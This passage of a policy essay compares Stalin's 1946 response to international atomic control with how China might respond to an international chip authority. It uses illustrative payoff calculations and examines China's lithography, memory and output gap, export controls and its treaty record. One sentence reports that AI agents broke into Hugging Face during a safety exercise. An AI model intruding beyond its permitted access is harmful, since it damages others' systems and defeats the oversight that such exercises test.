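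The available archives don't establish whether Stalin would have accepted international ownership on any terms. Holloway wrote in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) that the most important collections were still closed, because Stalin had involved so few people in nuclear policy. Much more material has become available since then, but by 2018 Holloway thought it would change only some details of his book, not the basic story. The cables between Stalin and Molotov from late 1946 show neither terms that Stalin would have accepted nor a decision to reject any terms at all.

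Even complete archives might not help much, since Stalin had no need to decide how to answer an offer he never received. The evidence suggests he would probably have refused any plan that stopped his bomb programme before it succeeded, but it is weaker on whether he would have refused one that let him finish first.

### A simple calculation

A lagging state can prefer catching up alone even without a leader like Stalin. Suppose it must choose whether to join an authority for the next 15 years, and we measure its benefits in units of one year's access to all the world's leading-edge output. Every number here is invented for illustration.

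If the state stays out, it gets 0.2 units a year until it catches up in year 5. After that it has a 70 per cent chance of getting 0.45 a year. Otherwise its programme has failed and it stays at 0.2. Its expected yearly benefit after year 5 is

0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.375.

If the state joins, it gets 0.35 a year so long as the authority keeps its word, which has an 80 per cent chance. If the authority breaks its word, the state gets only 0.05, because it has given up its own programme and has nothing to fall back on. Its expected yearly benefit is

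0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.29.

| Choice | Before catching up | Afterwards | Total over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out, catch up in year 5 | 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 | 10 × 0.375 = 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Stay out, catch up in year 10 | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 5 × 0.375 = 1.875 | 3.875 |
| Join | | | 15 × 0.29 = 4.35 |

The state refuses if it expects to catch up alone in year 5 and joins if it expects to catch up in year 10, even though the offer and the state's present weakness are the same in both cases. It switches from refusing to joining when the expected catch-up time passes about 7.3 years.

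Being further behind today makes joining more attractive. If the state got only 0.1 a year while it was behind, staying out would be worth 3.95 even if it could catch up in year 5, and it would join. A state with no programme would get 0.2 for all 15 years, or 3.0 in total, and would readily join. So a state refuses more because it is close to catching up than because it is behind.

Slow negotiations seem dangerous on the same numbers. A state ten years from success would join today, but after three years of talks it would be seven years from success and, still looking 15 years ahead, would narrowly refuse. The UN talks lasted more than three years.

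Whether catching up seems near also depends on how far ahead a government looks. With these figures, a state refuses whenever it expects to catch up in roughly the first half of the period it cares about. Holloway says that Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years. Over 25 years, staying out is worth 7.625 even if catching up takes ten years, while joining is worth 7.25. A leader looking 25 years ahead could therefore refuse even if he was fairly pessimistic about his scientists.

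### The danger of a race

The calculation counts only access to output. The main purpose of an authority is to avoid a dangerous race, and a state that values this may join for that reason alone. Let D be the harm that the state expects from 15 years of racing. It suffers this harm if it stays out, and also if it joins and the authority breaks its word, which has a 20 per cent chance. Joining is then better when

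4.35 − 0.2D > 4.75 − D,

or when D is greater than 0.5. In other words, the state joins if avoiding the race is worth more to it than half a year's access to everything the world produces. This is a low bar for anyone who thinks that a race could end in catastrophe.

If Zaidi and Dafoe are right about Stalin's attitude to arms races, his D was close to zero. American leaders were not very different. Zaidi and Dafoe write that most of them looked no more than about a decade ahead, and many were sure they could win a race. Warnings about the danger therefore did less to bring the two sides together than Bohr had hoped.

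### The risk of attack while catching up

A lagging state may also fear that the leader will attack before its programme succeeds. Suppose an attack would destroy the programme and leave the state with 0.2 a year for the whole period, a total of 3.0. Staying out then loses its advantage if the chance of such an attack is more than about 23 per cent. If the war also reduced the state's total by another 2 units, that threshold would fall to about 11 per cent.

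People in the United States and Britain did propose this. Zaidi and Dafoe name the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and pacifist, argued for threatening war.

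Stalin does not seem to have taken the risk very seriously. He saw that the United States was demobilising and tired of war, and he did not expect it to attack soon. In 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. The threat was also a weaker reason to accept the American plan than one would conclude from the numbers, because joining meant showing inspectors where the Soviet plants were while the Americans still had their bombs.

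### Concern for relative position

So far the state has cared only about its own benefits. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also care about the gap between themselves and others, since a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V),

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds the gap.

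This can push a lagging state in either direction, depending on what the leader gets. Suppose the leader, outside an authority, gets 0.6 units a year while it is ahead and 0.45 once the other state has caught up. If the other state catches up in year 5, the leader's expected total is 7.95, which is 3.2 more than the lagging state's.

Suppose an authority gives both states 0.35 a year if it keeps its word, and gives the leader 0.65 if it does not. The expected gap falls to 1.8. A lagging state that minds the gap even moderately, with k above about 0.29, would join although it expects less for itself. But if the authority gives the leader 0.5 a year when it keeps its word, the leader again expects 7.95, and the gap grows to 3.6. By joining, the lagging state would then expect both less for itself and a wider gap, so it has more reason to refuse the more it cares about its relative position.

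Powell disputed that k, a state's sensitivity to a rival's larger gains, is a fixed trait. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), he argued that states worry about a rival's larger gain when the rival could profitably use it to attack them. When war is too destructive to be worth considering, they can cooperate even if one side gains more.

On that view, k would have been high in 1946. A rival with a larger share of uranium plants is a far more direct danger than one with a larger share of wheat exports, because it can use the plants to make bombs. The order of steps the United States proposed would also have left all the finished bombs in American hands during the first years of the agreement. The later stages might have balanced the number of plants between the two countries, but a Soviet government that cared about relative position would have entered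 those stages from its weakest position.

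## How far China lags in chipmaking and how soon it might catch up

A lagging power that expects to catch up soon has the most reason to refuse international ownership, so whether China would accept an international chip authority depends partly on how close it is to the leading edge. In late 2026, its best AI chips were about four years behind the American ones, and its machines for printing chips were further behind. Chinese fabs make fairly good chips, but in small numbers and mostly with machines that China cannot yet build.

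### Printing fine lines without EUV

China's most advanced fabs belong to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Shanghai company. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it relies on immersion lithography, a form of DUV. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer focuses the light more sharply. A single exposure still cannot print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart, and an advanced chip needs some lines less than 40 nanometres apart.

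Fabs get round this by multiplying the lines after printing them. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and worked out how SMIC had made it on N+3, its newest process. For one layer, the machine seems to print lines 128 nanometres apart. The fab coats the sides of each line with a thin film, then removes the line, leaving two thinner ones. Doing this twice gives four lines for every one printed, 32 nanometres apart.

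This works, but each round needs extra coating and etching, and the fab also has to cut away lines the design does not need.

N+3 packs 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6, an older TSMC process, according to Tom's Hardware. But Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, uses a newer TSMC process for its latest chips, with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. Epoch AI, a research institute, expects TSMC's density advantage of about two to one to last through 2030.

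The Kirin chip is also inefficient. Ahmad and Wagner found that one of Apple's low-power cores did 20 per cent more integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core and used 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. They attribute part of the difference to Huawei's design rather than SMIC's process.

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips that work, so outsiders have to infer it. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies (single pieces of silicon) that escape them is roughly

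Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. With an invented D of 0.3, the larger die would have a yield of 14 per cent and the smaller one 30 per cent. With a D of 0.1 the yields would be 51 and 67 per cent, so a cleaner process leaves much less reason to shrink the die. Epoch AI thinks that yield probably explains Huawei's change. TSMC reportedly made many of the larger dies, whereas SMIC was expected to make far more of the smaller ones.

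### Huawei's output

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of each company's output, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) with the same total theoretical computing power.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does much less computing. Its strongest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's total computing output is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI puts the upper limit at 6 per cent.

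IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) gives an earlier, lower estimate, citing a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, enough for about 800,000 chips with two dies each. Neither estimate includes other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, whose target for 2026 was 500,000 chips. But Google, AMD and others also have AI chips made at TSMC, so including every company would probably not narrow the gap much.

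Much of Huawei's production so far has depended on foreign parts. The Decoder reports that Huawei got around export controls to stockpile over 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC. Epoch AI expects the stockpiles of foreign parts to run out in 2026.

### The shortage of memory

An AI chip is useful only if data reaches it fast enough, so the leading designs place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production. Of the 1.5 million chips in its estimate for 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and the remaining 750,000 use slower memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

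CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, planned to start limited production of HBM3E, a more advanced HBM, at the end of 2026. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips met specifications, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix of South Korea, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Samsung was already selling the next generation. A company would be unlikely to start production with yields that low if it expected HBM to become easier to get.

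Others see SMIC as the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that a shortage of advanced wafers limits China's AI chips more immediately than a lack of design skill, but they do not compare wafers with memory. In September 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend dies. Both views could be right, since Huawei may get enough wafers while the smaller companies go short.

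Memory should matter less over time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. That growth depends partly on denser chips, which require better lithography.

### Chinese lithography machines

China has begun making its own immersion DUV machines, and limited commercial use will follow, according to a July report, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that SMIC is testing a machine the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng helped to develop, and that Huawei is testing it on its own production lines. The lenses come from Zeiss, a German company that says it sells lithography optics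 only to ASML.

Another Chinese company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, claims that fabs have processed more than 10 million wafers on its "dry" machines, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). Dry machines work without the layer of water and print coarser patterns, so the claim is better evidence of reliability than of the ability to make advanced chips.

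EUV is much harder. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and mirrors then guide it to the wafer. Chris McGuire, a former American official who helped develop export controls, told Congress that if such a mirror were as large as the Earth, its worst bump would be less than two centimetres high. In the same testimony, McGuire (2025), *Protecting the Foundation*, he argued for tighter controls.

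Press reports in December 2025 described a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory, built by a team that included former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government reportedly wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

Chinese chip executives also described a lithography system that was far from finished. In March 2026 the heads of Naura, which makes chipmaking tools, the memory company YMTC and the design-software company Empyrean called for a national effort to build lithography systems between 2026 and 2030. Reuters' *China's Chip Bosses Urge Policy to Create 'China's ASML'* (2026) reports their argument that Chinese institutions had made separate breakthroughs in light sources, optics and the moving stage that holds the wafer, but that nobody had combined them into a complete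 system. An ASML machine has 100,000 components from 5,000 suppliers, and the executives wanted the government to pool money and staff under a single integrator. Their account is hard to reconcile with a nearly finished machine in Shenzhen, but easier to reconcile with a crude one.

By September Huawei was playing a similar role for DUV, funding suppliers and getting their tools into fabs, according to Stanciuc. In October, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but did not say when they would appear, according to the Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

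Two start-ups have since offered more detail about their light sources:

- Langdao Silex showed a prototype in Shanghai, switched off, and claimed an output of more than 15 watts. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* relays an estimate from the research firm TrendForce that the company needs another three to five years to commercialise it. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. The true gap is probably wider, because Langdao seems to have measured its light at the plasma, before the mirrors lose some of it.
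- EUVIC Optics raised about $7 million in November, as *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports. Its founder says its prototype can already help to inspect chips and develop the light-sensitive coatings that wafers need. A single ASML EUV machine costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Export controls and American chips in China

The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, at American request. According to McGuire, the United States has gone much further since October 2022, barring American companies from shipping any tools to advanced Chinese fabs or servicing the tools already there. The looser Dutch and Japanese rules allow sales of some DUV machines, and ASML's staff still maintained equipment at SMIC and Huawei when McGuire testified in November 2025.

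For the next few years, servicing the chipmaking machines China already has will matter more than selling it new ones. YMTC and CXMT have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but yields at Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's service. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would press allies to stop servicing the machines. The bill is not law, and the Dutch government opposes it.

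The United States has both tightened and loosened its rules on chip exports to China. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations old, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity sold in the United States, and the chips must first pass through the United States for testing and a 25 per cent tariff. Newer Nvidia chips remain barred.

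Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing also restricts them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each in recent months. American regulators rate an H200 about the same as an H100 in computing power, so the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026.

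Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress estimates that this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). An American rule of 16 November aims to restrict it by requiring a licence to export chips for any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the estimate for 2027 may prove too high. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips.

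### When China might catch up

Estimates of when China will catch up differ partly because they refer to different achievements. ASML's chief executive said in December 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years from matching his company's best machines, while Huawei says it will match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

| Who | What China would have | When | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
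| Chinese government, according to press reports | Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 | An official goal |
| People close to that project | The same | 2030 | Inside knowledge, from unnamed sources |
| TrendForce | A commercial EUV light source from Langdao | 2029 to 2031 | The state of one company's prototype |
| Chip executives | A complete lithography system | By 2030 | A request to the government, not a forecast |
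| Huawei | Density comparable to a 1.4-nanometre process | 2031 | Stacking and better design |
| Epoch AI | Its own advanced lithography machines | Probably after 2030 | The state of Chinese efforts |
| ASML's chief executive | Machines equal to ASML's best | 2034 to 2039 | Experience of building them |

A working prototype only has to make some good chips, but volume production needs many machines running day and night, and the power of the light source limits how many wafers each can print in an hour. Langdao's claimed 15 watts is comparable on paper to Western and Japanese sources of the late 2000s and early 2010s. ASML's 250-watt machines came most of a decade after those. China may go faster, because its engineers know that the method works and it can hire people who have done it before. Even so, if a prototype made its first chip in 2028, China would probably not have enough production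 machines for a large fab until several years later.

Parity is harder still because the leader keeps improving. Suppose China's yearly output of computing is 1/R of the leader's, and that China's output grows by a factor of c each year and the leader's by a factor of g. If c is larger than g, the number of years to parity is

t = ln R / ln(c/g).

Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and Nvidia give an R, the ratio of the leader's output to China's, of about 25. If the leader's output doubled every year and China's tripled, China would catch up in about 8 years. If China's grew 2.5 times a year, it would take about 14 years, and at equal rates China would never catch up. These growth rates are invented, but they show why the date of China's first EUV machine does not by itself determine when China would reach parity.

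Huawei hopes to depend less on EUV by stacking two layers of transistors, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more into the same area. It says the first phone processor with this design is in mass production and has 53.5 per cent more transistors per unit of area (Global Times, *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*, 2026). The first AI chip to use the method is due in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to start stacking much denser layers two years before that. TSMC aims to offer its own 1.4-nanometre process by 2029, so even if everything went to plan, Huawei would reach its density target two years after TSMC.

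Most of these forecasters have a stake in the answer. Huawei wants customers to believe in its chips, and ASML wants governments to believe that controls on its sales achieve little or backfire. The long estimate from ASML's chief executive goes against that interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. Epoch AI shows most clearly how it reached its forecast, which is that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, but that forecast depends heavily on memory and lithography remaining scarce.

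### China in 2026 and the Soviet Union in 1946

When Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet Union was about three years from its first bomb. China is probably further than that from volume production with EUV, and much further if ASML's chief executive is right. Foreign materials helped both programmes get started. Kurchatov used German uranium, and Huawei used TSMC dies, which gave it something to sell while SMIC expanded. But the Soviet Union soon controlled much more uranium in Eastern Europe, whereas China has to learn to make most of what it lacks.

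China is also less secretive about its products than the Soviet Union was. American analysts in 1947 had to guess at Soviet reactors from shipments of calcium, but Ahmad and Wagner could study SMIC's best process by cutting open a phone. Huawei also presents its plans at engineering conferences. The lithography project and SMIC's yields are much harder to observe. Analysts could repeat the CIA's mistake over uranium there, dismissing a real advance because they are sure China can't progress without EUV or foreign memory.

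Unlike the Soviet programme, which produced no weapon until 1949, China can use inferior chips now. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950, but the two may be able to move the same amount of data per dollar. Huawei also partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking 384 of them into one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. So China can train and run AI models while it tries to catch up, though it pays more for the chips and uses more electricity. In the earlier calculation, the lagging state got a fifth of the world's leading-edge output while it was behind. Huawei makes far less than that. China makes up some of the difference with American chips, but much of that supply depends on licences that Washington can withdraw.

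## How China would be likely to answer a proposed chip authority

Nobody has offered China a place in a chip authority, so any account of how it would answer is an inference. The best evidence comes from nuclear treaties that China faced while it was behind, and from its conduct over AI and chips since 2023. In the nuclear cases China had to make real decisions about its own weapons, but Mao Zedong's government made the earliest of them. The recent evidence is closer to the subject, but nobody has asked China to give up a factory.

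A Chinese delegate supported the majority plan in 1946. He represented the Nationalist government, which lost the civil war and moved to Taiwan in 1949, so his vote does not indicate Beijing's views.

### The test ban of 1963

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground. China was preparing its first test, which would be in the atmosphere, and it did not manage an underground one until 1969. The treaty therefore let the three leading powers keep developing their weapons, while signing it would have stopped China from developing its own.

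China refused to sign. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on 16 October, the day of China's first nuclear test, called the treaty "a big fraud" meant to consolidate the three powers' monopoly. It pointed out that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing. It also described how the monopoly felt to countries outside it: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty."

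China had reason to think the treaty was partly aimed at it. President Kennedy had told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on ways to limit or prevent a Chinese bomb. Moscow had also agreed in October 1957 to supply China with technical data for making nuclear weapons, but by China's account it cancelled the agreement in June 1959. China named its bomb project 596, after that year and month.

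Beijing answered the treaty with a counterproposal. Premier Zhou Enlai sent it to all heads of government, and Peking Review (1963) printed it. Every country would destroy its nuclear weapons. As first steps, governments would dismantle their bases abroad, set up zones free of nuclear weapons, stop transferring weapons and data, and end all tests. China had neither bombs nor nuclear bases abroad, so only the end to testing would have constrained it much. Zhou's text did not provide for inspectors.

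China's proposal was very close to the one Gromyko made in 1946, although China was quarrelling openly with the Soviet Union when it made its own. Chinese diplomats may have borrowed the idea, but such a proposal suits any lagging power, which can continue its own programme while the leader refuses.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

China also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it condemned as discriminatory because a few states could keep their nuclear weapons. But China could have joined at the start and kept its own, because the treaty counts any country that exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state.

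China's refusal is therefore hard to explain as a lagging power's attempt to protect its programme. Beijing was trying to lead the developing countries against both superpowers, and it did not hold China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. The government in Taiwan had signed the treaty in China's name, which gave Beijing another reason to reject it.

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. By then it wanted foreign trade and a way out of the isolation that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France had also announced that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. The treaty did not require China to give up any weapons, and China carried out its largest underground test about ten weeks after joining.

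So China can drop an objection of principle when its other interests change. But the rule it accepted in that case let it keep everything it had built, whereas the chip authority would take over China's advanced fabs.

### Bargaining over the test ban of 1996

The Geneva talks on a complete nuclear test ban, from January 1994 to August 1996, are the best evidence of how China bargains when it intends to sign. On 5 October 1993, China declared that it wanted a treaty by 1996 and tested a bomb the same day. It conducted six more tests during the talks. On 29 July 1996, it announced a test that day and a moratorium from the next in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996). China signed the treaty in September, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs records in *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

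China was still far behind the United States when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), with 45 tests against more than 1,000. But it waited until it had what its government called a "capable and effective" force. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, by Zou Yunhua, an army officer on the Chinese delegation, gives this force as one reason for signing and the wish for a peaceful setting for economic growth as another. Some other scholars think that China gave up real security interests to be seen as cooperative.

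In Geneva, China fought hardest over inspections. *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's UNIDIR history of the talks, describes a delegation that feared espionage and interference in China's sovereign affairs. The delegation wanted inspections to be a rare last resort, after compulsory consultations. It also opposed letting the United States use its own satellites and spies to justify an inspection, saying that China had been a victim of false American intelligence before. Sha Zukang, the head of the delegation, accused those who would use such information of acting as self-appointed world police.

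The chairman's draft let a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 26 votes, order an inspection. Sha wanted two-thirds, or 34 votes, and threatened not to sign. He and the Americans settled on 30. Western, Eastern European and Latin American countries together hold exactly 26 seats, so under the draft they could have sent inspectors into China without a vote from Africa or Asia. They now need at least four more votes. These countries would rarely all vote together, since they include Russia, but the American negotiator recognised that China feared being outnumbered by the United States and its allies.

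China supported some international machinery. It wanted the treaty organisation to have its own satellites and about 60 sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion. Most delegations thought the satellites too expensive, and some pointed out that national satellites could do the same work. China had fewer satellites of this kind than the Americans, so an internationally funded system would have reduced its disadvantage. This is the closest China came in these talks to favouring an international body that owned important technology, though the body would have used it to monitor explosions rather than to produce anything.

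China has also accepted monitoring equipment on its soil. The Chinese government (2022) reported that it had built ten monitoring stations and a radionuclide laboratory for the test-ban treaty organisation, and that it was the second-largest contributor to the budget. But China has not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States. The treaty is not in force, partly because China insisted that every state able to test a bomb must join first. American officials have accused China of conducting small tests in secret, which it denies.

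In 1963 China rejected a nuclear test ban treaty that would have stopped its program before it had a bomb. It signed another test ban in 1996, after it had finished testing. China might have signed in 1963 too if it had already completed its tests, though by 1996 it was also much richer, less isolated and no longer under Mao.

### Official positions on AI governance

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, and supports an international governing body within the United Nations framework. China's action plan of July 2025 also calls for building more computing infrastructure and helping developing countries.

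A chip authority would fit parts of these texts because it would be international and could end the American-led control of advanced chips that Beijing resents. But it would be a technological monopoly by design, and China would have an equal right to develop chips only in the sense that nobody could make them outside the authority.

Beijing has since created its own international body. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. Iran and Vietnam were among the countries that signed two weeks later. Neither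 the United States nor the Netherlands joined.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. These aims do not require any member to hand over a chip plant. China's enthusiasm for the organisation is good evidence that Beijing wants international institutions with many friendly members, but poor evidence that it would join one with few.

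### Self-reliance and Nvidia's chips

China's domestic statements about technology are less cooperative. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must rely on itself in AI, including advanced chips and basic software. The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. The government had already set up a third national chip fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

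The Chinese government's treatment of Nvidia suggests that it will make sacrifices for this goal. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, an AI chip weakened to comply with American export rules. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip that could let someone track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The regulator published no technical proof, but it had reason for concern, because members of Congress had proposed a law requiring exported AI chips to report their location.

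According to press reports, officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told the largest internet companies to stop testing and ordering another chip Nvidia had made for China. By November the authorities had reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Beijing later restricted the far stronger H200 too.

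China did not let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so it was not simply seeking as much computing power as possible. But the restrictions do not prove that it would refuse guaranteed access. An American president can stop H200 sales at any time, which makes relying on them riskier for a company than relying on a guaranteed supply. Beijing may also have been protecting Huawei's market or bargaining for better chips.

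Chinese companies seem to want foreign chips more than their government does. They still buy H200s when Beijing lets them, and they rent large numbers of American chips abroad. They would probably favour joining a chip authority if their quota were large, though Huawei and SMIC would have the most to lose.

### The dialogue of 2026

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House expected a meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a similar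 intrusion in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel (*US, China plan AI incident channel*).

In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November, Washington restricted China's remote access to AI chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

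The dialogue has not covered ownership. The experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the dialogue to produce technological cooperation or comprehensive rules. McGuire, the former American official, thought its limited results might already be close to the most that relations allow.

Two Chinese scholars commented on the Shenzhen meeting in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wanted officials to put the leaders' existing understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said Washington must take concrete steps to deal with the friction its new chip rules had caused. Neither discussed international ownership, and Global Times is a state newspaper, so their comments mainly indicate what Beijing was willing to see in print.

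### The order of steps

He Weiwen's remark suggests that China would probably want the United States and its allies to lift their export controls before it declared its stocks of chips or handed over a fab. Gromyko similarly wanted the bombs destroyed before international controls began. Lifting export controls is much easier than destroying the chips now in American data centres, and Beijing already asks for it.

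The United States could reasonably object that if the controls ended in the first year, China could buy EUV machines, learn to use them and leave the authority in the fifth year. The United States could stop further deliveries but could not take back what it had already sent. Washington would therefore want China's fabs under international ownership before the machines arrived. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same commitment problem in 1946, and both Washington and Beijing could cite history to support their fears.

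China would have fairly strong evidence that foreign promises to share technology are unreliable. The Soviet Union broke off its nuclear help to China after less than two years. The United States stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, then eased its rules on the H200 in January 2026 and tightened those on remote access in November. Some of these reversals favored China, but together they would make any American promise about the fifth year of a treaty hard to believe. Stalin had much less experience of broken American promises about technology.

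But China would lose less than the Soviet Union if the leader stopped halfway. The Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium to a rival with atomic bombs while having none of its own. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so a stalled chip treaty would leave it poorer and weaker in AI but would not expose it to an attack it could not answer. In the earlier calculation, a state needs less confidence in its partner when it would lose less if the partner stopped. China's argument about the order of steps is therefore somewhat weaker than the Soviet Union's was, even though China has better grounds for distrust. The argument would become stronger if a lead in AI could itself threaten China's nuclear deterrent, for example by making its missile submarines much easier to find.

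### Inspectors

The Soviet fear that inspectors would find targets for bombers hardly applies to China. American satellites can already see its fabs, and SMIC publishes the addresses of its main ones.

China is also more open to foreigners than Stalin's Soviet Union was. ASML's engineers were still servicing machines in Chinese fabs in late 2025. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times. In a more recent document on nuclear disarmament, *Positions and views of the Government of China*, Beijing accepted that effective verification makes compliance more credible.

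China would still have secrets to protect. Inspectors who searched for hidden fabs could learn how far its EUV project had got, how many foreign parts it had stockpiled and who had supplied them. Exposing the suppliers might do the most immediate damage, because American officials could use their names to impose sanctions within weeks. China would not get those suppliers back if the authority then failed.

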